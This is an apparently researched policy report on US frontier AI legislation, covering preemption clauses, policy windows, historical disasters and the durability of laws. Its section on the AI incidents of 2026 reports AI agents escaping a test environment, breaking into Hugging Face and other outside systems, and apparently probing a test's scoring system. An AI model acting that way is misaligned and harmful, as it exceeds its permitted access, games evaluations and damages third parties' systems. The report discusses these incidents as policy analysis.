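The June draft, which its sponsors called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, included a three-year freeze on any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but left general laws and rules on the use of AI in place. Trahan's office said that, besides the frontier laws, the freeze would affect a Californian law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and parts of another on labelling AI-generated content.

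Bullock thought courts would apply the clause more widely. A federal law stopped states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk was in effect such a rule. By the same reasoning, a state law on how companies operate chatbots for children might be invalid if developers could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock expected the draft to override parts of a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He was even more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as models became more dangerous.

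Two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, who also leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. His group had been running ads against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts.

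The draft's three-year limit reassured few of them. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". The federal duties would have expired at the same time as the freeze unless Congress renewed them, so both sides would have had something to lose. But Congress can extend a temporary limit on the states, as it did with tobacco, and by 2029 companies would have built their practices around one set of rules.

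### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

By the time Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July, they had narrowed the preemption clause considerably. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children, and control over their own purchases. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal law.

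The change won over several critics. According to Capitol Releases, the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the draft, supported the bill. In comments that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan collected in *What They're Saying*, Bullock called it the best AI safety bill yet introduced anywhere. He had predicted that most safety advocates would accept preemption if it only replaced state frontier laws with equivalent federal ones. The office did not quote the CCIA.

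The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still had problems for advocates of strict rules. Section 9 has no end date, unlike the freeze in the June draft. It would also take effect immediately, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks and undergo an audit, so state duties could disappear before federal ones began. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

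The clause could also leave some developers with no reporting duty. It covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty applies only to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, so states might be unable to require reports from smaller developers. Commerce officials could not extend the federal duty to those developers either, because they could raise the threshold but not lower it. The word "new" is also likely to lead to lawsuits. California could argue that SB 53 is not new, but the sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois.

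### Trahan's change to a floor

Trahan's 19 November outline changed Section 9 to floor preemption, so that more protective state laws would survive. The table compares her outline with the earlier proposals.

| Proposal | What states could not do | Expiry | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Regulate AI development, or penalise developers for others' unlawful use of their models | None given | A request to Congress, not a bill |
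| Discussion draft, June | Specifically regulate the development of any AI model | After three years unless renewed | The sponsors replaced it with separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Add duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | None | With the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Trahan's outline, November | Apply rules weaker than the federal ones | None given | No full text yet |

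The outline does not say who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Reporting deadlines are easy to compare, but some other rules are not. Suppose federal law requires a yearly audit by a private firm, and a state requires one every two years by a public body. The state audit is less frequent but more independent. The car-emission law offers one way to settle such cases. California itself determines whether its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones, and a federal agency can reject that finding only on limited grounds. A similar clause for AI would favour the states, though the history of the car standards suggests that a hostile administration would look for ways around it.

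The change also puts Republican support at risk. Obernolte, who wanted preemption from the start, had not agreed to the change by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. In September, Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote on a combined AI package in December. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Industry has a reason to hold out for a ceiling because a floor would still need Republican votes in the next Senate. But delay also has a downside for industry, since without a federal law, existing state rules stay in force and states can keep adding more. For example, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session.

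## Disasters and elections as openings for new law

A bill that Congress has neglected for months can pass quickly after a disaster or an election. The political scientist John Kingdon explained how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

### Kingdon's model

Kingdon argued that three parts of policymaking develop largely separately. People come to see some condition as a problem that government should solve. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. Elections and shifts in public mood make leaders more or less willing to act. A new law becomes likely when someone connects a problem, a proposal and favourable politics during a short opening, which Kingdon called a policy window. He compared it to a space launch window, because a team that misses it has to wait for the next one. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*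 (2026) explains that a crisis can open the window, but so can the "policy entrepreneurs" who make these connections.

Disasters and elections favour different proposals. The political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis, quoted on Marc Hudson's website, explains that some policymakers start from a problem and look for a solution, while others start from a policy they already like and look for a problem to attach it to. A disaster usually prompts the first kind of search and an election the second. After a disaster, campaigners therefore need to show that their bill would help prevent another, and after an election, that it delivers what the winners promised.

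The model is hard to test because anyone looking back at a successful law can find an opening before it. Disasters that led to little legislation are a useful check. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Thomas Birkland found that most focusing events, his term for sudden, rare and harmful events, change which issues dominate a policy area. According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, they help groups that want change partly because the people in charge have little time to present the event favourably.

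Disasters draw attention much more often than they lead to legislation. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to press Congress for research and safer buildings. For most of the period he studied, no comparable group pressed Congress after hurricanes, so it mainly discussed relief for the places that were hit.

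### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began hearings on the American drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. In 1961 he introduced a bill that would have required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to license new drugs to competitors after three years. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes his investigation as independent of the government's review of thalidomide. By June 1962, senators had removed the licensing clause in committee, and government officials and committee staff had agreed on further cuts at a meeting that Kefauver didn't know about.

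Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it for sale because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. In July 1962 Kefauver alerted the press to the story to revive his bill. Americans learned that the company seeking approval had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials, and that about 20,000 patients had received them. Seventeen American children were born with deformities linked to the drug.

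In response to the scandal, Congress added controls on drug trials to the bill. Companies would have to satisfy the FDA before testing a new drug on people, and doctors would generally need patients' consent. Kefauver's requirement that companies prove a drug worked also survived. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* describes the standard as "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October. But the Senate refused to restore the licensing clause, the measure on prices that had been Kefauver's main aim.

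Senators could easily connect drug trials, but not patents, with the children thalidomide had injured. The requirement to prove effectiveness was less closely tied to the disaster, since thalidomide did work as a sedative and Kelsey had kept it off the market under a 1938 safety law. Kefauver got this requirement partly because he had a bill ready when the public demanded action. A disaster can therefore help pass provisions it doesn't strictly justify, but it helps less with a clause that threatens an industry's profits and is unrelated to the disaster.

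### The Equifax breach

In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed that hackers had stolen personal data on more than 140 million Americans. Congress held hearings and members introduced data security bills, but it passed no general law requiring companies to protect such data or to tell people about a theft. In October the Senate voted to cancel a rule that would have made it easier for consumers to join together to sue financial companies. In 2018 Congress made its main concession to consumers by letting them freeze their credit records for free.

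Proposals for a national law had existed for more than a decade, but companies wanted it to replace state laws, while consumer advocates and many state officials refused to give up stronger state protections. Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency and generally wanted less regulation. The harm was also hard to see because few people could trace a particular loss to the breach. One comparison cannot show which difference from 1962 mattered most, but frontier AI regulation also faces a dispute over preemption, a president opposed to regulation and a lack of visible victims.

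### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped an environment for testing their hacking abilities and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring system worked. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta later reported that their own models had broken into outside systems.

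Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to keep the ability to slow or stop their systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to the breach, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting date of 13 July, before the disclosure. Other responses also had earlier origins.

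| Subject | Before 21 July | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown powers | Draft of the AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July |
| Audits | June House draft | FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July |
| Incident reports | A House Republican's bill, introduced on 25 June | Both July bills would require reports |
| Liability | Hawley and Durbin's 2025 bill | Hawley's investigation and hearing in September |
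| Government tests before release | Trump's voluntary system, ordered in June | Bill for compulsory reviews, announced in September |
| OpenAI's position | Support for audits in Illinois | Call in September for compulsory national rules |
| Lawsuits over the breach | None | A nonprofit sued in September and California in November |

The investigation of OpenAI and the lawsuits could not have happened without the breach. The July bills probably could have, though the breach gave their sponsors a better argument and may have sped them up. It is less clear whether the proposal for compulsory reviews depended on the breach. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine powerful models, with a possible 30-day extension. The bill followed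 the incidents, but it was also a response to Trump's decision in June to keep such reviews voluntary.

OpenAI's change in position was smaller than it looked. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. But Sam Altman had already asked Congress for licensing in 2023, and a national law could also free the company from stricter state laws.

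Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on the incidents on 30 September. He said Altman had declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that many criminal laws depend on proving human intent, which is difficult when an AI agent acts by itself. He suggested strict liability if an agent injures someone or damages critical infrastructure, so victims would not have to prove the developer was careless.

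Legislators still disagreed about China after the incidents. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told the hearing that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely. By early December, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI in response to the incidents. The incidents had made loss of control a concrete subject for legislators, but the known damage was to companies' systems, so campaigners had nothing as powerful as the injured children of 1962.

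### The November election

The election created a different opening by giving Democrats both chambers of Congress. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. NBC's figures were 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre built nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

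Local votes were even clearer. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) counts 40 victories in 41 votes on measures to limit data centres, including a ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. The article also reports its own August survey of 1,000 adults, in which opponents of data centres favoured Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%. A link remained after adjustment for party, ideology and demographics. The survey cannot show whether data centres changed anyone's vote, since people may have adopted the views of candidates they already liked.

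When researchers asked respondents the reasons for their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. An exit poll question that combines AI and data centres cannot separate these concerns. The election therefore gave a stronger mandate for limits on data centres than for audits of frontier models, although politicians can claim a mandate for both.

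The new majority can investigate companies without Trump's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects members' promises to do so. Many of the promises made in late November concern the chipmaker Nvidia and its sales to China, and those investigations could take time away from frontier safety. Hearings can still give campaigners evidence for a later bill, as Kefauver's did.

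Democrats also have to decide which committees will handle AI. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) argues for a single committee drawn from both chambers, on the grounds that AI systems may soon automate AI research. Some incoming House committee leaders already oppose a special panel. Lau and colleagues report that Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea. A dispute over committees could use up months of a short opening.

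On 19 November, House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that will endorse bills and arrange briefings after serious incidents. Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists three co-chairs and 26 other founding members. Eight of the 29 are Republicans, including three from Utah, where the White House had helped stop a frontier AI bill that year. The caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, and its members disagree widely. Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development, while Jay Obernolte has sought to limit state regulation. The caucus may be most useful to members outside the main AI committees, who otherwise have little say in a bill.

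### A deal now or a better bill later

Rep. Ted Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress, before pending bills lapse on 3 January. In August he argued that it should pass in 2026 because AI agents were already breaking into other companies' systems, according to his website. A deal now would also come from a Republican Congress, which might make it easier for Trump to sign. If campaigners wait, another crisis could take over the agenda, or the companies' voluntary accord with the president could persuade legislators that the problem is under control.

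The case for waiting is that Democrats will soon control the committees and can write stronger bills. More than 50 advocacy groups have asked the party's leaders to choose committee chairs who support binding safeguards and oppose preempting stronger state laws (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries*). State laws also remain in force while Congress delays, so developers still face some regulation.

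However, Trump keeps his veto, and waiting may not change what he is willing to sign, even though it should improve what Congress offers. Supporters of regulation would do well to accept a narrow law on shutdown powers or incident reports in December if it leaves the states free to act. A deal with ceiling preemption is much harder to justify, because the coalition would give up existing state protections just before it gained more influence over the federal text. Congress would have little time to pass either, and Crowell & Moring think it may also use the session to restrict exports of AI chips.

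### Are laws written after a shock badly made?

Critics argue that frightened legislators pass whatever proposal is available, without checking whether it would work. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued this in 2005 about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate accounting law that Congress passed in July 2002 after the collapse of Enron and a huge fraud at WorldCom. She found little research supporting several of its main rules, such as the ban on auditors selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

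Preparation can help Congress act quickly without acting carelessly, but it improves a law only if people test the proposal against evidence and revise it when something unexpected happens. Reformers had promoted some of the ideas in Sarbanes-Oxley for years, but an old proposal is not necessarily a good one. Kefauver had spent more than two years gathering evidence before thalidomide became a scandal, yet even the 1962 law is disputed. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. His critics answered that the decline had started earlier and that some of the missing drugs might not have worked.

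The Kill Switch Act still needs that revision because it might not apply to the Hugging Face breach, which its sponsors cite as the reason to pass it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to other parties, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. To cover similar incidents, the sponsors would need to include models that companies use internally and end the testing exemption once an agent reaches an outside system.

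## Why some laws last and others are undone

Opponents who lose the vote on a law can try to undo it later, when fewer people are paying attention. For a coalition, a law lasts only as long as it serves the coalition's aims, which it can stop doing while still on the books. Legislators can repeal a law or amend it to make it stronger or weaker. Officials may lack the money or the will to enforce it. A law can also become obsolete when circumstances change. This could happen to frontier AI laws that use a threshold of 10^26 operations if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer.

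The Affordable Care Act of 2010 survived years of Republican attempts to repeal it, but Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. It also repealed a tax on expensive health plans and abolished a board that would have controlled Medicare's costs. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told the Niskanen Center that some of the economists who helped design the law had expected these cost controls to matter most.

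### How a law gains or loses supporters

Policy feedback is the way a law, once in force, creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. American pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War are a classic example. The pensions gave veterans a reason to join the Grand Army of the Republic, their largest organisation, which then set up a committee in Washington to lobby for better pensions. The government's Bureau of Pensions also grew, and its officials had their own reasons to want the programme to expand. Any politician who wanted to cut the pensions then faced opposition from both groups.

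Businesses can come to support a law once they have made investments that pay off only if it stays in force. But some policies never take hold, and others weaken their own support (Galvin 2020).

The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways a policy can undermine itself. It may impose losses that organised groups did not foresee. Politicians may draw voters' attention to what they lose under the policy, which works because people usually mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Experts may develop alternatives over time, so that abandoning the policy no longer means returning to the old problem.

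In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, with large majorities from both parties. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, older people protested at having to pay more immediately for benefits they would receive later, and Congress repealed most of the law the next year. Leicht sees the same weakness in laws on future AI risks, because companies bear the costs at once but few people notice when a disaster has been prevented.

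### Airline deregulation and the 1986 tax reform

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why some widely praised reforms last while others erode. According to Brown University's summary, he found that lasting reforms destroy the old policy subsystem of officials and interest groups.

Airline deregulation has lasted partly because it changed the industry that might have fought to reverse it. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and which routes each airline could fly. Congress ended those controls in stages and closed the board at the end of 1984. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, new carriers entered the market, and several old ones went bankrupt. Companies that had profited from the old rules had adapted or disappeared, and the survivors no longer had an agency to lobby for protection. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*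 finds that consumers have benefited, though the transition was long and difficult and some critics want more regulation again.

The 1986 tax reform cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and paid for it by closing many tax breaks. Both parties supported it, but it left the old subsystem in place. The same congressional committees still wrote tax law, and each industry still had a strong reason to ask them for its own exemption. Taxpayers as a whole gained from a simpler system, but few would fight any one exemption. By 1993 the top rate had risen to 39.6%, and Congress had begun adding new tax breaks. Mehrotra and Bayer conclude that later laws substantially eroded the reform's gains but did not completely overturn them.

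Deficits also pressured Congress to raise tax rates, so lobbying was not the only cause. Congress passes tax bills often, which gives lobbyists regular chances to change the law a little at a time. Restoring the Civil Aeronautics Board, by contrast, would have taken a major new law.

The 1990s reforms of federal purchasing fell between these two cases, and Patashnik's assessment of them was mixed. According to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008), Patashnik thought the reforms had won over career officials and created new supporters among technology suppliers. But the old interest groups survived, including the lawyers who made a living by challenging government contracts. Steve Kelman led the reforms, so he had a stake in how they were judged.

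### What studies of repeal and amendment found

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. According to Patashnik's summary, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years, and a 1% chance of being ended outright. Over a decade, that adds up to about a 37% chance that Congress will change or end the programme, but only about a 10% chance that Congress will end it. Programmes that lasted ten years became much safer. The study also found that changes in the parties' strength in Congress strongly affected survival.

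Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead (2015) assembled a database of major repeals over more than 130 years and found that repeals became more common when a united party won a majority after a long time in the minority. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* explains why repeal is usually difficult. A new law can include something for many legislators, but a repeal mostly offers them a yes-or-no choice. Groups that benefit from the law will also fight to keep it, and the party that passed it will defend its record. In 60 years of bills, repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills.

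Patashnik also reports their finding that the mix of parties behind a law matters more to its survival than its total number of votes. For example, a later Congress is more likely to repeal a law that passed the House with 220 votes from the majority party than one that passed with 110 votes from each party.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Maltzman and Shipan found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones, but they measured durability by amendment, not repeal. A compromise between two parties may give both a reason to change the details later, while a law that only one party supports gives the other a reason to repeal it. In a later project, Maltzman and Shipan found that simpler, less divisive laws went longer without amendment, and that laws passed under divided government were more likely to end up in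 court.

A federal AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would need support from both parties, so these studies suggest that later Congresses would be relatively unlikely to repeal it but quite likely to amend it. The prospect of amendment need not worry a coalition that accepted a partial law, since it would want changes too. These findings are correlations, however, and a difficult subject may both divide Congress and lead to laws that need more revision.

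Support from both parties does not guarantee that a law will last. Both parties backed the 1988 Medicare law, but Congress repealed it in 1989 after the people it was supposed to benefit turned against it. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* notes that this repeal does not fit all of Ragusa's conditions.

### The clean-energy credits of 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 tested whether a party can protect a law by spreading its benefits into its opponents' districts. Democrats passed it without any Republican votes. It offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories that made clean-energy equipment, and companies announced most of the resulting investment in districts with Republican representatives. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their speaker not to repeal the energy credits "prematurely". Ragusa thought the law had a good chance of surviving,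 partly for this reason.

President Trump had promised to end the credits, and conservative House Republicans wanted the savings to help pay for tax cuts. In July 2025 he signed a budget bill that cut many of the credits. The Senate had just removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the same bill.

| Credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended it after September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and insulation | Ended it after December 2025 |
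| Wind and solar plants | Limited it to projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or begin operating by the end of 2027 |
| Batteries, geothermal plants and new nuclear plants | Kept it in full for projects that start construction by the end of 2033 |
| Clean-energy factories | Kept most of it, but ended support for wind components after 2027 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept it until the end of 2032 |
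| Carbon capture | Kept it and raised the rate for some uses |
| Low-carbon fuels | Extended it from 2027 to 2029 |

Many of the surviving credits came with new limits on Chinese ownership and parts. The credits that survived tended to have Republican supporters who cared about something other than climate. Oil companies wanted support for carbon capture, farm groups for fuels made from crops, and utilities for nuclear power. Wind and solar also brought money to Republican states, but many Republicans saw them as a Democratic cause. Future buyers of electric cars were too scattered to organise, and many did not yet know they would want one.

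Local benefits still had some effect. Republican senators including Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Chuck Grassley of Iowa helped wind and solar developers get an extra year to start construction, and the Senate dropped a proposed tax on their projects. But only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, so almost all the signatories of the 2024 letter who were still in the House went along with the cuts. The factories in their districts gave them a reason to bargain, but loyalty to the president and the wish for tax cuts mattered more. The law they were cutting was also less than three years old, and many of the planned factories had not yet opened.

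Republicans could repeal the credits through reconciliation, with 50 senators and the vice-president's vote. Opponents of a federal AI law would probably need 60 Senate votes to repeal duties such as audits and incident reports. They could cut the regulator's budget much more easily.

### Biden's executive order

President Biden's 2023 order on AI had no such protection. It required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Civil-rights and safety groups defended it, but a president can revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress, so they had no chance to block the repeal there. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back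 in office.

Some of what the order started survived. State legislators put its computing threshold into their own frontier AI laws. The government's AI Safety Institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with less emphasis on safety. Its later history supports Leicht's December 2024 argument that institutions arouse less opposition than binding rules, but that the American institute was vulnerable because of its link to more contentious policy.

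Rules on the government's own use of AI also partly survived. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) compares a 2024 memorandum to federal agencies with its April 2025 replacement. The new version kept human oversight, a right to appeal and lists of the AI systems in use. It dropped the requirements to tell people that an agency had used AI and to let them opt out. The lists began in 2020, during Trump's first term, and Congress had since written them into law, so they were harder to dismiss as Biden's policy.

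### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI law was a statute, but its opponents defeated most of it before it took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that affect decisions such as hiring and lending. Its other duties included risk-management programmes and impact assessments (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

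Technology companies used the time to press for changes. In 2025 Democrat Robert Rodriguez, the law's Senate sponsor, resisted proposals to weaken it, as did consumer and labour groups. Legislators could agree only to postpone it until June 2026. xAI then sued, with the Justice Department's support. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state's attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan committee recommended the changes in the replacement law, which Polis signed in May.

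Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Companies must still disclose their use of AI in important decisions and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. These duties start in January 2027.

The delay kept the original law from gaining supporters. No job applicant had used it to challenge a rejection, and few companies had spent enough on compliance to prefer keeping it. The Illinois audit requirement has the same weakness, because developers have until 2028 to get it repealed before any auditor has a contract that depends on it.

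### The EU's 2026 amendment

The EU amended its AI Act just before some of its main requirements were due to take effect. European companies had asked for a pause, arguing that they could not comply while the technical standards were unfinished. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Digital-rights groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed it as a retreat from protections the EU had promised. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over AI in regulated products held up a deal negotiators had expected in late April. The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

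According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, companies got 16 more months to meet the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and 12 more for AI in regulated products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reports that machinery also moved towards its own sector's rules. But the amendment did not roll back anything already in force, and it added two bans. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes new prohibitions covering sexual deepfakes, which became a scandal after Grok produced them.

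Duties on the developers of general-purpose models were already in force and survived. As in Colorado, opponents did best against rules that had not yet taken effect. However, the unfinished standards would have been a reason for delay even without industry lobbying. Reopening the law also let legislators strengthen it, which opponents of weaker rules in Colorado did not manage to do.

### Who would defend a frontier AI law

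Patashnik warns that a policy is likely to run into trouble if its benefits are spread thinly and its costs fall heavily on a few. Frontier AI laws fit that description. Whether they last may therefore depend on smaller groups that gain income, authority or protection from them.

Developers' compliance staff have a reason to support a law that protects their jobs, but their employers decide what to lobby for. Spending on compliance can weaken an employer's opposition because repeal then saves it less. Suppose a developer must spend $12 million to set up a compliance system and then $1 million a year to run it for ten years. Repeal would save it $22 million before it sets up the system, but only $10 million just afterward. A developer that expects repeal will delay spending the $12 million and so have more reason to lobby for repeal. Maltzman and Shipan similarly argue that companies will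 avoid investing in compliance with a law they expect to change. A credible start date can therefore make a law more durable by persuading developers to invest.

Independent auditors would have a stronger reason to defend a law that generates their income, though they would also depend on the developers they inspect. Insurers could use audit results and incident reports to price AI liability cover. So far they have limited reason to campaign, because the state frontier laws do not require developers to buy insurance, and some insurers have tried to exclude AI risks from their policies.

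In the 1940s, Social Security administrators defended the federal pension programme while it was young and had few beneficiaries, and they later helped to expand it. New York's planned office for frontier AI could play a similar role. California sends incident reports to its emergency services office, which has less to lose if the law is undone because AI is a small part of its work.

These laws protect whistleblowers, who can supply evidence that the laws are still needed. Whistleblowers are unlikely to be an effective lobby by themselves, since there are few of them and speaking out can end a career. State attorneys general and legislators have been much stronger defenders. They fought the 2025 moratorium mainly to keep their own authority, much as governors and hospitals helped save Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, during the fight over the Affordable Care Act.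 If a federal law gave state attorneys general a role in enforcing it, they would have a reason to defend it too.

### Opponents who were never persuaded

Opponents who remain unpersuaded make an attempt to reverse a law more likely. Patashnik observes that groups that lose the vote on a law can regroup and return. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) examines three American laws whose opponents ran major repeal campaigns. The campaign against Prohibition, the constitutional ban on alcohol, succeeded in 1933, 14 years after the states ratified the ban. Labour unions have never won repeal of a clause in a 1947 law that lets states ban compulsory union fees. The Republican campaign against the Affordable Care Act failed in 2017.

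Mayhew and Yan chose three cases with unusually intense opposition, so their examples cannot show how often such campaigns succeed. Policy feedback helps explain the results. Prohibition had few beneficiaries with a financial reason to defend it, and during the Depression governments wanted the tax revenue from legal alcohol. By 2017, millions of people had health insurance through the Affordable Care Act, and hospitals and some Republican governors depended on its funding.

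The studies of repeal suggest that opposition from a political party is more dangerous to a law than opposition from an industry. Business groups opposed the 1993 family leave law, and it is still in force. A party can win an election and control the agenda, and it has a reason to attack its rival's achievements. Votes from Republicans such as Nathaniel Moran might therefore do more to help a federal frontier AI law survive than an endorsement from another AI company.

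If Congress passed such a law in 2027, the ten years when it would be most at risk would include three presidential elections. Patashnik advises legislators to make a programme permanent if its beneficiaries are scattered, and to put expiry dates only on programmes whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal. The June draft went against this advice by letting its duties on developers expire after three years. But AI changes so quickly that a permanent duty could survive every attempt at repeal and still become obsolete. Supporters can reduce that risk by letting a regulator update the computing threshold and audit standards, though a hostile administration could use the same power to weaken them.

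## How far past campaigns are a guide to AI

Much of what campaigners believe about winning and keeping laws comes from famous cases, such as the end of the British slave trade and the treaty on the ozone layer. These cases are a biased sample, and the problems they addressed differ from frontier AI in ways that matter more for some tactics than for others.

### Why famous campaigns mislead

Historians write less about campaigns that failed. Suppose 1,000 campaigns each try to pass a law and 800 of them hold marches. Suppose also that marches make no difference, so 10% of campaigns succeed with or without them.

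| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held marches | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Held no marches | 20 | 180 | 10% |

80% of the failed campaigns held marches, the same share as among the 100 successful ones, so the comparison gives no evidence that marches work. Someone who studied only the successes would see that 80 of them held marches and might conclude that they helped. Even a harmful tactic can look effective when only successes are studied. If marches cut the chance of success from 15% to 8%, 64 of the 94 successful campaigns would still have held them.

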